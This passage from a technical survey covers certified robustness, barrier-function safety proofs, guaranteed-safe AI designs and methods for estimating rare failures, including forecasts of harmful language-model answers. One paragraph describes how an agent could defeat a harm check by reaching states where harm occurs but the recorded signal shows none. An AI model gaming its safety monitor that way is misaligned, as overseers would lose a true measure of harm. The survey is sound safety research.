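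The certified threat can also differ from the real one in size. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, studied practical rules that a language model writes for computer systems. In one task, the rules decided which requests to admit to a batch on a graphics processor without knowing how many more would arrive. Rules selected for their average improvement beat the simplest rule, which admits requests in order of arrival, by 29.8% on average. However, they did worse than it on 7.5% of request streams, mostly short ones. As with the average certified radius, the average hid losses on some inputs because gains on others were large.

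Finding the worst case for such a rule means comparing it with the best possible decisions, which is feasible only for small problems. Karimi and colleagues therefore tested two kinds of feedback for the language model. One was the largest shortfall that a search could find on small problems. The other was the average of the worst 5% of cost differences between the new rule and an existing one, measured on a sample of realistic workloads. They then tested the rules produced with each kind of feedback on larger workloads.

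In matching pairs as they arrive, rules improved on the worst small case did substantially worse than the existing rule in the worst 5% of large workloads, while rules improved on sampled workloads did better than the existing rule. In online packing, the rules improved on sampled workloads did worse than the existing rule on 11% of workloads, compared with 0.08% for the rules improved on the worst small case. In routing network traffic, the two sets of rules performed about equally. Protection against the worst small case therefore carried over to large problems in some tasks but not others. The experiments tested written rules, not neural classifiers, but a robustness score measured only on small networks or images may also not hold for larger ones.

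Karimi and colleagues' method can certify, with 99% confidence, that a new rule is better than an existing one both on average and in the worst 5% of cases. They warn that if two new rules are each certified against the same existing rule, the certificates do not show which new rule is better, so the two need a direct comparison. But if rule B is certified against A and C against B on the same workloads, then C also improves on A.

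### A protocol for comparing methods

The following steps remove most of these causes of a wrong order:

1. Use the same test images, norm and radius for every method, and choose the radius from the threat the system faces. If the comparison uses smaller networks or problems than the real system, repeat part of it at full size.
2. Use the same budget. For smoothing, this means the same N and α. For a deterministic verifier, it means the same program, hardware and time limit, with timeouts reported as undecided.
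3. Train each method with several seeds, and give every method the same effort in tuning. Tune on images that are not in the test set.
4. Give a confidence interval for each score and for the difference between methods.
5. Report certified accuracy over a range of radii or, for smoothing, the distribution of vote shares.
6. Attack every network with the same strong attack, and compare the order of attacked accuracies with the order of certified ones.

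The number of seeds needed in step 3 depends on the gain. If the standard deviation between seeds is s, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of s√(2/n). A gain g is twice this standard error when n is 8s²/g². Detecting a gain of five points would take about 270 runs per method with Le and Cao's MNIST spread, and 45 with their largest spread on the Martian images. With a spread of half a point, two or three runs are enough to detect a gain of one point, though estimating the spread itself takes a few more.

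Step 4 has to allow for the number of test images. A certified accuracy of 60% has a 95% interval of about ±3 points with 1,000 images and ±10 with 100. When two methods are tested on the same images, the interval for their difference can be much narrower, because only the images where their results differ affect it. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, 50 are certified only for the first network and 20 only for the second. The difference is 3 points, with an interval of about ±1.6, so the first network is ahead even if the separate intervals overlap.

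For step 6, Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and there are n methods without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

It equals 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. De Palma tested four certified training methods, each with and without an adversarially trained teacher. Their average scores on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with ranks in parentheses, are:

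| Method | Certified accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP with teacher (CC-Dist) | 64.43% (1) | 70.62% (1) |
| SABR with teacher | 64.33% (2) | 70.09% (3) |
| MTL-IBP with teacher | 64.09% (3) | 70.51% (2) |
| SABR | 63.54% (4) | 68.25% (7) |
| CC-IBP | 63.51% (5) | 69.03% (4) |
| MTL-IBP | 63.21% (6) | 68.71% (6) |
| IBP-R with teacher | 61.74% (7) | 68.98% (5) |
| IBP-R | 60.84% (8) | 67.53% (8) |

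The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/504, or 0.81. For the same eight methods on Tiny ImageNet, ρ is 0.90. These methods are closely related, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from eight independent methods. It also doesn't prove that either ranking is correct, since an attack can be misleading too.

De Palma compared six of the methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the correlation, adjusted for a tie, is −0.23. All six certified accuracies lie between 34.89% and 35.16%, a range narrower than any one method's confidence interval. Their order is therefore mostly chance, and the negative correlation is not evidence that certified scores are misleading there.

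The choice of methods has a larger effect on the correlation. Adding the adversarially trained teacher to the eight methods at 2/255 lowers it from 0.81 to 0.27, because the teacher ranks first on attacked accuracy but last on certified accuracy. The correlation of 0.81 supports using certified scores to choose among networks from certified training, but not between certified and adversarial training.

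## Extending a per-input certificate to a system in operation

A certificate covers one input at one moment. A system in operation receives unlabelled inputs, some of which an attacker may already have altered. Its operating conditions may differ from those of the test set, and it may run for millions of steps. Per-input certificates are therefore only part of the argument that the whole system is secure or safe.

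### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They point out that the certified radius is a bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, although researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already pushed an image into the wrong class, the certificate may be for the wrong answer, and the nearest input with a different answer may be the original image.

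One example is a constant classifier that gives the same class 75% of the votes for every input. With Gaussian smoothing, every input gets a certified radius of 0.67σ, attacked or not. The classifier would have low certified accuracy on a labelled test set, but an operator without labels sees only that every input has a certificate.

Certificates can also help attackers, who can skip the region within the certified radius when searching for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also worry that certification may provide "more security theater than actual security", because a customer who hears the word "guarantee" may drop other defences.

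Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend certification with two theorems. The first establishes that certified accuracy on a test set is also a lower bound on accuracy for new inputs that an attacker changes by at most ε. It assumes that changes of this size never alter the true label, and that the new inputs, before the attacker changes them, come from the same distribution as the test set.

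The second theorem concerns a system that abstains unless it can certify the input at radius ε. As with smoothing certificates, an attack of size up to ε cannot have changed a certified answer. Mangal and colleagues conclude that a certified input is not an adversarial example.

This conclusion is compatible with Cullen and colleagues' claim that a certificate cannot show whether someone has attacked an input. The two seem to conflict because they use different definitions and assumptions. For Mangal and colleagues, an input is adversarial only if the attack changed the answer. An altered image can pass their test, and an answer that was wrong before the attack stays wrong. They also assume that the attacker respects the limit ε. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant under such a limit, but doubt that real attackers will keep to it.

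If a system abstains whenever it cannot certify an input, an attacker must change the input by more than ε to get a different certified answer. With a smaller change, the original input would lie in the certified ball around the changed one and so have the same answer. If the system can also certify the original input, the change must be larger than 2ε, because two certified balls with different answers cannot overlap. Neither bound restricts an attacker who can put a sticker on the object or turn the camera.

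The two papers also disagree about abstentions. Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable information an operator can act on. Mangal and colleagues say that a failed check guarantees nothing, and that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a system less useful. An abstention is a good reason to send an input to a person, but it is weak evidence of an attack, because many ordinary inputs also fail certification. The operator also needs enough people to review the many abstentions an attacker could cause.

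Cullen and colleagues accept the defence that a partial improvement from certification is still an improvement, but they expect false confidence to cancel the benefit. They support this prediction about human behaviour mainly with an analogy to privacy guarantees, not with data on users of certified classifiers. Mangal and colleagues address the objection that real attackers do not keep to norm bounds. They reply that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", and that if a second network judges similarity, an attacker can fool both networks. They treat robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. Their argument supports certificates as a necessary condition for security, which is consistent with Cullen and colleagues' view that certificates are not sufficient.

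### Natural changes outside the certified set

Fog, a dirty lens or a new camera can change an image by far more than a certified radius. Raising every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 5% of the full range changes the image by about 2.8 in ℓ2 norm, more than five times a radius of 0.5. The operator can still obtain a valid certificate for the brightened image, but the certified prediction may be wrong or the radius smaller.

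In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured how image corruption affects the certified radius under randomized smoothing. They used CIFAR-10-C, which contains copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For changes that affect broad areas of the image, such as fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast, the average certified radius was up to 54% smaller at the most severe level than on the original images. Fine-grained changes such as pixel noise and compression reduced it much less.

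The 54% includes both wrong answers and smaller radii. Networks trained for robustness without certificates remained accurate on the corrupted images, so the images were still recognisable. In a second test, Sun, Mehra and colleagues added a single wave pattern of ℓ2 length 4 to each image. With broad or medium-sized waves, the average certified radius was below 0.3 for all three training methods tested.

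These results weaken one of the arguments of Mangal and colleagues, who cite evidence that robustness to small changes also improves robustness to unfamiliar data. The benefit seems to depend on the training method. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports that its method, CAT-RS, had the highest average certified radius of the methods compared on all 15 corruption types and improved accuracy on 11 of them. SmoothAdv, which also searches for difficult noise during training, did not improve average accuracy over plain Gaussian training. Sun, Mehra and colleagues obtained average gains of 18.3% on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 by training on images with randomly altered wave patterns. They warn that one set of corruptions may favour a particular method, so gains on that set may not carry over to another set.

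Researchers can enlarge the set of input changes that a certificate covers. *GSmooth* (2022) extends randomized smoothing to transformations such as blur by adding noise to the transformation itself. However, the designer has to describe each transformation mathematically in advance, and images from an outdoor camera will include some that the designer did not describe.

An operator can learn most by labelling a sample of images from the site and recomputing certified accuracy on them. Between these checks, the operator can track the share of inputs that receive a certificate, which requires no labels. A sudden fall in that share suggests that conditions have changed, but a steady share is less informative, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would have every input certified under any conditions.

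### Failure over many steps

Suppose a controller fails at any given step with probability 0.0001. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N.

For 10,000 steps, this is about 0.63. The union bound, which adds the probabilities and does not require independence, gives 1, which is uninformative. The last column of the table shows how small the per-step probability must be for the union bound on the total to stay below 1%.

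| Steps | Chance of failure, independent steps | Union bound | Per-step limit for a 1% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 100% | 10⁻⁷ |

For the total failure probability over 10,000 steps to stay within 1%, each step can have a failure probability of at most 1 × 10⁻⁶. Assuming that failures are independent barely raises this limit, to 1.005 × 10⁻⁶. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. In a year of continuous operation it takes 315 million steps, and the same 1% total allows 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ per step.

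Dependence between steps can greatly change the chance of at least one failure. At an average rate of 0.0001 failures per step, the chance of any failure in 10,000 steps is only about 1% if failing steps come in bursts of 100, but 100% if every run fails exactly once, at a random step. The 63% calculated for independent steps is a valid upper limit for dependent steps if the bound of 0.0001 holds after every possible failure-free history, not just on average.

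The false-certificate rate α of randomized smoothing also accumulates across steps. Even perfect certificates for every step would not guarantee safety, because a controller can give a stable answer each time and still steer a vehicle into a position from which no action avoids a crash. Ruling that out requires a proof about how the vehicle's state changes over time.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function assigns a number V(x) to each state x of a system, such as its position and speed, so that the states with V(x) ≤ 0 form a region the system never leaves. Let f(x) be the next state under the controller, and let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that the state is safe. The proof needs two conditions:

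1. Every state with V(x) ≤ 0 is safe, so h(x) ≤ 0.
2. Every state with V(x) ≤ 0 leads to another such state, so V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

If the system starts in the region, the second condition keeps it there after one step, and so after every later step. The first condition ensures that all these states are safe. Checking a single step is therefore enough for a run of any length, and no failure probability accumulates.

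For example, suppose a heating controller reduces the difference from the target temperature, x degrees, to 0.8x at each step, and any difference of up to one degree is safe. The function V(x) = |x| − 0.5 meets both conditions, because a difference of at most 0.5 becomes a difference of at most 0.4.

The spare 0.1 allows for error in the model of the room. If the real temperature differs from the prediction by up to 0.1 degrees at each step, the difference still never exceeds 0.5. In general, suppose the predicted next state is wrong by at most e and V has Lipschitz constant L. The second condition then has to become

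V(predicted next state) ≤ −L·e.

Without this extra margin, the proof covers only the model.

### Learned barrier functions

For complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to represent V. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this for nine control tasks, including a pendulum, a quadrotor and a robot dog. They use a value function, which is closely related to the barrier function and has to meet the same two conditions. They first use an attack to find states that violate a condition, and train the network on those states. Once the attack finds hardly any, they run a complete verifier to check for the rest, and resume training if it finds one.

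The proof has to cover the whole range of states rather than a small ball around an image, and the verifier must analyse the controller, the system model and V together. Yang and colleagues therefore worked with systems of only two to six state variables. Verifying a fairly small network for a system with four variables could take more than two hours.

Yang and colleagues also found that training on counterexamples tends to shrink the safe region, sometimes until nothing is left. An empty region satisfies both conditions because it contains no state that could violate them. A verified barrier function is therefore useful only if its region contains the states in which the system has to operate. To counter the shrinkage, they reward the network for including safe states that lead into the region in one step.

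Their verifier requires piecewise linear functions, so for tasks with nonlinear dynamics they replaced the equations of motion with a neural network fitted to data. They acknowledge that this introduces a mismatch with real robots, and treat the fitted network as the system to verify. For the robot dog, the network represents the robot and its controller together, and they prove that the dog simulated by this network avoids obstacles. Extending the proof to the real robot would require a proved limit on the fitting error and a margin like the one in the heating example.

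Some of these networks form a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. It uses two networks per task, one from before training on counterexamples and one from after. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT, each settled all 12 properties, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The even split suggests that the earlier network failed and the later one passed in each task. If so, a barrier function that fits its training data well can still be invalid. SuperSimple, which does not split a problem into cases, found all six counterexamples but no proofs.

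Rounding can also affect verification results, as a competition benchmark on adaptive cruise control shows. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties and found counterexamples to the other 16. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so at least one property has both a proof and a counterexample. None of the three tools received a penalty, which suggests that the extra counterexample fell just short of a violation, by no more than the permitted rounding tolerance. The designer of a real cruise controller would want a larger safety margin.

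### Barrier functions for random disturbances

If gusts of wind or sensor noise have no fixed limit, no region is safe forever, and the proof can only bound the probability of failure within N steps. It uses a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. At the starting state, B is at most η. At each step, its expected value may rise by at most c:

E[ B(next state) ] ≤ B(x) + c.

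The probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is then at most

η + cN.

The proof uses the sum of B and c times the number of remaining steps. This sum starts at no more than η + cN, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. Because the sum is also non-negative, Ville's inequality implies that the probability of it ever reaching 1 is at most its starting value. The sum is at least 1 in every unsafe state, so the probability of entering an unsafe state within N steps is at most η + cN.

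The choice of B has a large effect. Suppose the heating controller is also subject to random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and starts at the target temperature. Both B(x) = x² and B(x) = x¹⁶ have η = 0, but c is 0.01 for the first and about 0.000031 for the second. This example is simple enough that a direct calculation with the normal distribution is also possible.

| Upper bound on the chance of failure | 50 steps | 10,000 steps |
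|---|---|---|
| B(x) = x² | 0.5 | 1 |
| B(x) = x¹⁶ | 0.0016 | 0.31 |
| Direct calculation | 0.0000001 | 0.00002 |

All three bounds are correct for the same controller. The higher power helps because it stays close to zero until the temperature is near the limit. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) also uses polynomials of degree up to 16 and finds that, up to a point, higher degrees can prove a required level of safety for a less forceful controller. It compares its bounds with 5,000 simulated runs. In a one-dimensional example, letting the permitted rise depend on the current state gave a tighter bound than a constant c.

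*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) compares proved and simulated safety for a system with two state variables. An optimisation program computed the controller and the barrier function together, so neither is a neural network. Without an obstacle, the proved probability of staying safe for 50 steps was 0.98, and the computation took about 2.4 seconds. With an obstacle, the proved probability was 0.96, while simulations gave about 0.99.

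The proven upper bound on the failure rate is thus 4%, while the observed rate is about 1%. If the simulation had 500 runs, as in the case without an obstacle, 1% is five failures, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. The bound would then be about 2 to 12 times the true rate, which is tight compared with the heating example. But the simulations use the same model as the proof, so their agreement is not evidence that the model is right.

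Model error adds its own term to the bound. Let d be the largest difference, at any step, between the probabilities that the model and the real system assign to the same event. Values of B above 1 can be cut to 1 without affecting the proof, and the expected value of B can then differ by at most d. The bound becomes

η + (c + d)N.

With d = 0.001, the bound of 4% over 50 steps rises to 9%. Over 10,000 steps, d has to be below 10⁻⁶ to keep the total under 1%, even if the rest of the bound is zero. Confirming such a small d from data is hard for the same reasons that estimating rare failures by testing is hard.

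### Proofs for AI agents

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes building powerful AI systems around quantitative guarantees of this kind. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) summarises the design as three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a safety specification that defines which states are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. The motivation is that testing cannot guarantee safety, even when it finds nothing wrong.

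The heating controller has all three parts. Its world model is the rule that x becomes 0.8x, and its specification is the limit of one degree. For an agent that writes software or handles money, nobody has a comparable model or a complete definition of harm. The controllers that Yang and colleagues verified have at most six state variables, so the proposal would have to scale far beyond them. Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the programme.

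They address one part of the problem, which is how to bound the risk of an action when the correct world model is unknown. They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. A majority vote can overlook a danger that only the correct member foresees. Following the most pessimistic member is always safe, but one absurd theory could then block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory by its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data D so far. For an action in context x, they pick the theory τ with the largest value of

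P(τ | D) · P(harm | x, τ, D),

and use that theory's own estimate of harm as the bound. If it is too high, the system rejects the action.

Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 0.9 and predicts a 1% chance of harm, while another has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts a 50% chance. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its predicted chance of harm gives 0.009 and 0.05. The second product is larger, so the bound is the second theory's prediction, 50%. An average weighted by the posteriors would give 5.9%.

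Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, this bound is never below the true probability of harm. The proof requires independent observations and a countable list of theories that includes the true one. The result is asymptotic and doesn't give the number of observations needed. With too few, the bound can be far too low. Suppose the true theory has a posterior probability of 0.01 and predicts harm with probability 90%, while a false theory has a posterior probability of 0.99 and predicts harm with probability 1%. The method multiplies the two probabilities for each theory and reports the harm prediction of the theory with the larger product. The products are 0.009 and 0.0099, so it reports a risk of 1% when the true risk is 90%.

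Data correct such an error faster when the theories' predictions differ more. If an event happens 2% of the time but a false theory predicts 1%, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory rises by an average of 0.0039 per observation. Overturning odds of 1,000 to 1 against it therefore takes about 1,800 observations.

### What a finite-time harm bound costs

An agent's observations are not independent, because each action affects what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for such dependent data, again using Ville's inequality. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of one divided by its posterior probability never rises. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability therefore never falls below δ times its prior probability (its probability before any data). The system can then use as its bound the highest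 estimate of harm among all theories whose posterior is at least δ times their prior. This bound holds at every step of the run with the same probability.

Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of at least 0.001, and δ is 0.01. The threshold is then 10⁻⁵, so a theory with a probability of one in 100,000 can block an action. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and the total risk from them must stay below 1%, it may take each action only if every theory above the threshold puts the risk below one in a million. Adding δ brings the guaranteed bound on total risk to 2%.

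More data remove some of the pessimistic theories. In the earlier example of 2% and 1%, a false theory with the same prior probability as the true one falls below the threshold after about 2,900 observations on average. But if a false theory differs from the true one only about an action that the agent never takes, the data never reduce its weight relative to the true theory's. An agent that rejects an action because of such a theory never collects the evidence that could refute the theory. Bengio and colleagues deliberately avoid relying on dangerous exploration, so some of this caution may be permanent.

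The assumption that the list includes the true theory is harder to defend for the world at large than for a heating system. If the true theory is missing, the posterior for independent data concentrates on the listed theories closest to it, and the bound applies to their estimates of harm. Those estimates may be wrong, because two theories can predict ordinary data almost equally well and still disagree about a rare disaster.

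Computing the exact posterior is also infeasible for a rich set of theories, so a real system would need a learned approximation. An average error of 10⁻⁴ might barely affect ordinary predictions, but it is ten times the threshold in the example and could hide the one theory that predicts the harm. Bengio and colleagues list imperfect estimation and the difficulty of representing harm among the open problems.

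They also describe how an agent might defeat the check. If the system measures harm from a recorded signal, the agent may be able to reach an unusual state in which harm occurs but the record shows none. A bound on recorded harm would then still be correct, but it would not limit the actual harm.

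## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

The proofs described so far need either a network that a verifier can analyse or a trustworthy model of how the system behaves. For a large network, an operator may have neither, and the best available bound may be the trivial one that the failure rate is at most 100%. The operator can still run the system and count failures, but if failures are very rare, a practical number of tests will probably produce none. The operator then has to work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be given that no failures were observed, or make failures more common in the tests and correct the estimate accordingly.

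### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each independent test with probability μ. The chance that n tests are all clean is (1 − μ)^n, which is close to e^(−μn) when μ is small. This chance falls to 5% when μn = ln 20, or about 3. After n clean tests, the operator can therefore state with 95% confidence that

μ ≤ 3/n.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million thus takes about three million tests without a failure. The 3 rises to 4.7 if one of the n tests fails, or to 6.9 if there are no failures but the required confidence is 99.9%. For the controller in the earlier example, which completed a million runs without a failure, the rule gives an upper limit of 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ at 99.9% confidence, compared with 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ from the empirical Bernstein bound.

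A system needs a failure rate far below the target to pass reliably. With a true failure rate of one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. That chance rises to 74% if the rate is one in ten million.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent draws from operating conditions. Three million inputs made by slightly varying 3,000 recorded scenes may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent tests, which would give a limit of one in a thousand. The rule also assumes that the operator recognises every failure. If the checking program catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The system must also stay the same, and the operator must not keep restarting the count. Suppose a developer responds to each failed test series with an ineffective fix, then starts again. If the true failure rate is one in a million, there is a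 64% chance that at least one of twenty series of three million tests has no failures.

A method that only runs the system needs at least 950,000 runs to guarantee with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. That is about a third of what the rule of three requires. Suppose a system never fails, and its possible inputs are divided into a million equally likely groups. Fewer than 950,000 runs would leave more than 50,000 groups untested. If the system instead failed on every input in one randomly chosen group, its failure rate would be one in a million, but the results would be the same more than 5% of the time. The method therefore couldn't rule out that rate with 95% confidence. A guarantee from fewer runs requires knowledge of the system's internals, such as a verifier's bounds, or an assumption about where failures can occur. Importance sampling, multilevel splitting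 and extrapolation can all use far fewer runs, but they normally produce estimates rather than guarantees.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests the system on failure-prone inputs, then corrects for having chosen them. Off-policy evaluation uses the same kind of reweighting.

1. Choose a proposal Q, a distribution that produces failures more often than the operating distribution P.
2. Draw N inputs from Q and run the system on each.
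3. Give each failure x the weight P(x)/Q(x), and each success a value of zero.
4. Average these N numbers to estimate the failure rate under P.

Suppose a system fails when a normally distributed sensor error is more than five standard deviations above its mean. The true failure rate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million. If the proposal is the same bell curve centred on the threshold, half the draws are failures. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is 7.5% of the true rate. Plain testing would need about 614 million runs for the same precision.

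Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the variance of the estimate, relative to μ², into two parts:

(1/N) · [ (1 − s)/s + χ²/s ].

Here s is the share of proposal draws that fail, and χ² measures how far the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the mix in operation. In the sensor example, the first term in the brackets is 1 and the second is 4.7, so making failures more common under the proposal would help less than matching the mix in operation.

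If the proposal misses a failure mode, the estimate can be badly wrong without any warning. Suppose the system also fails when the error is more than 4.5 standard deviations below the mean. The true failure rate is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, but the proposal produces such an error only about once in 10²¹ draws. The method is still correct on average over endless repetitions, because such a draw would have a weight above 10¹⁵. In practice, 1,000 draws give an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly one-thirteenth of the true rate, with an apparent error of only 7.5%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues warn that the weights of observed failures do not prove that the proposal covers unobserved ones.

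The operator can obtain a guarantee by taking a tenth of the draws from the operating distribution. No importance weight can then exceed 10, so standard concentration inequalities apply. But only these ordinary draws can be relied on to reveal a failure mode that the proposal distribution misses, so the operator needs about as many of them as the rule of three requires.

### Multilevel splitting

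Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more likely events and multiplying their conditional probabilities. For example, a failure rate of one in a billion is the product of nine conditional probabilities of one in ten. Kahn and Harris used the idea in 1951 to study particle transmission, and *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. The method needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to failure and reaches zero at failure, such as the negative of the margin.

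1. Draw N inputs from the operating distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that a tenth of the inputs reach, or zero if at least a tenth already fail.
3. Record the share of inputs that reach the level, discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level. The acceptance rule keeps the inputs distributed as they would be in operation, given that they reach the level.
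5. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 random steps per level. Estimating a failure rate of one in a billion with these settings takes about 90 million network evaluations. If the inputs at each level were independent, the standard error would be 9% of the true rate. Plain testing would need more than 120 billion evaluations to achieve the same standard error.

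One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, with 500 properties that formal verification had already shown to be true or false. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172 false properties, while plain random sampling missed eight of them even with ten billion samples. A typical run took three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling. Both methods estimated a failure rate of zero for each of the 328 true properties. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), researchers have also applied splitting to autonomous driving policies.

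If the estimate is positive, the method has found counterexamples, which prove that the property is false. However, the size of the estimate is guaranteed to be accurate only in an idealised version of the method. The method returns zero when its running estimate falls below a chosen threshold, because otherwise it would never finish on a system that cannot fail. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't prove that the property holds.

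Splitting also depends on the score rising on the way to a failure. In the ten-input network described earlier, the margin stays constant until all ten inputs are above 0.9, so nearly every sample has the same score and the method has no higher level to move to. In a less extreme case, the score rises towards one failure mode but not another. The surviving samples then cluster around the first, and their random steps may never reach the second.

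### Extrapolating the upper tail

Extrapolation fits a curve to the highest scores in a small test and reads off the scores to expect in a much larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict harmful answers from language models. Such a model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows a given behaviour. The forecast works as follows:

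1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of the share of queries with at least that score, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, and an assumption about the shape of the tail. If p is written as 10^(−k), the line means that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose p is at least 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest 1% of queries and at least 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest 0.1%. The factor is then 2/3, and the forecasts are 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000. If the second measurement had been 10^(−4.5), the forecast for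 100,000 queries would be only 0.3%, so small errors in the highest scores can change the forecast greatly.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, a measurement that takes a single pass through the model. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

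The forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers. In a smaller experiment that measured elicitation probabilities from repeated answers, the average error was 0.17 orders, but those probabilities had to be large enough to show up in 100 to 500 answers.

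These results don't provide a guaranteed upper limit on the risk. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and did not test what happens when the kinds of queries change or attackers adapt to the model. The method can also fail because of a rare type of query. If one query in 50,000 is of a type that nearly always succeeds, there is a 98% chance that a test of 1,000 queries includes none of that type, and then the ten highest scores don't reflect it. Among 90,000 queries in operation, there is an 83% chance that at least one is of that type.

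### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a test in which they could check the estimates. They fed random tokens (words or fragments of words) to three small language models with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. To get reference probabilities, they used about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions. The chosen tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for most of these tokens to come up even once in plain sampling.

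Two of the methods used importance sampling, with the model's gradients guiding the search for inputs that produce the target token. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations, its internal values. The better of these two, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many would produce the target token. The combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

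Wu and Hilton measured errors by the Itakura–Saito loss. If μ is the true probability and m the estimate, the loss is

μ/m − ln(μ/m) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Importance sampling had the lowest loss, followed by QLD. However, the importance-sampling methods often found no input that produced the token and returned zero, which has infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

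*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returned to the same test with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. It also applied multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the text. When the loss penalised errors in both directions about equally, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than splitting because QLD tends to overestimate. An operator's choice of method therefore depends on how serious each kind of error is. Some differences may also be due to noise in the reference values, since a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds, partly because the activations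 they sample may not correspond to any real text.

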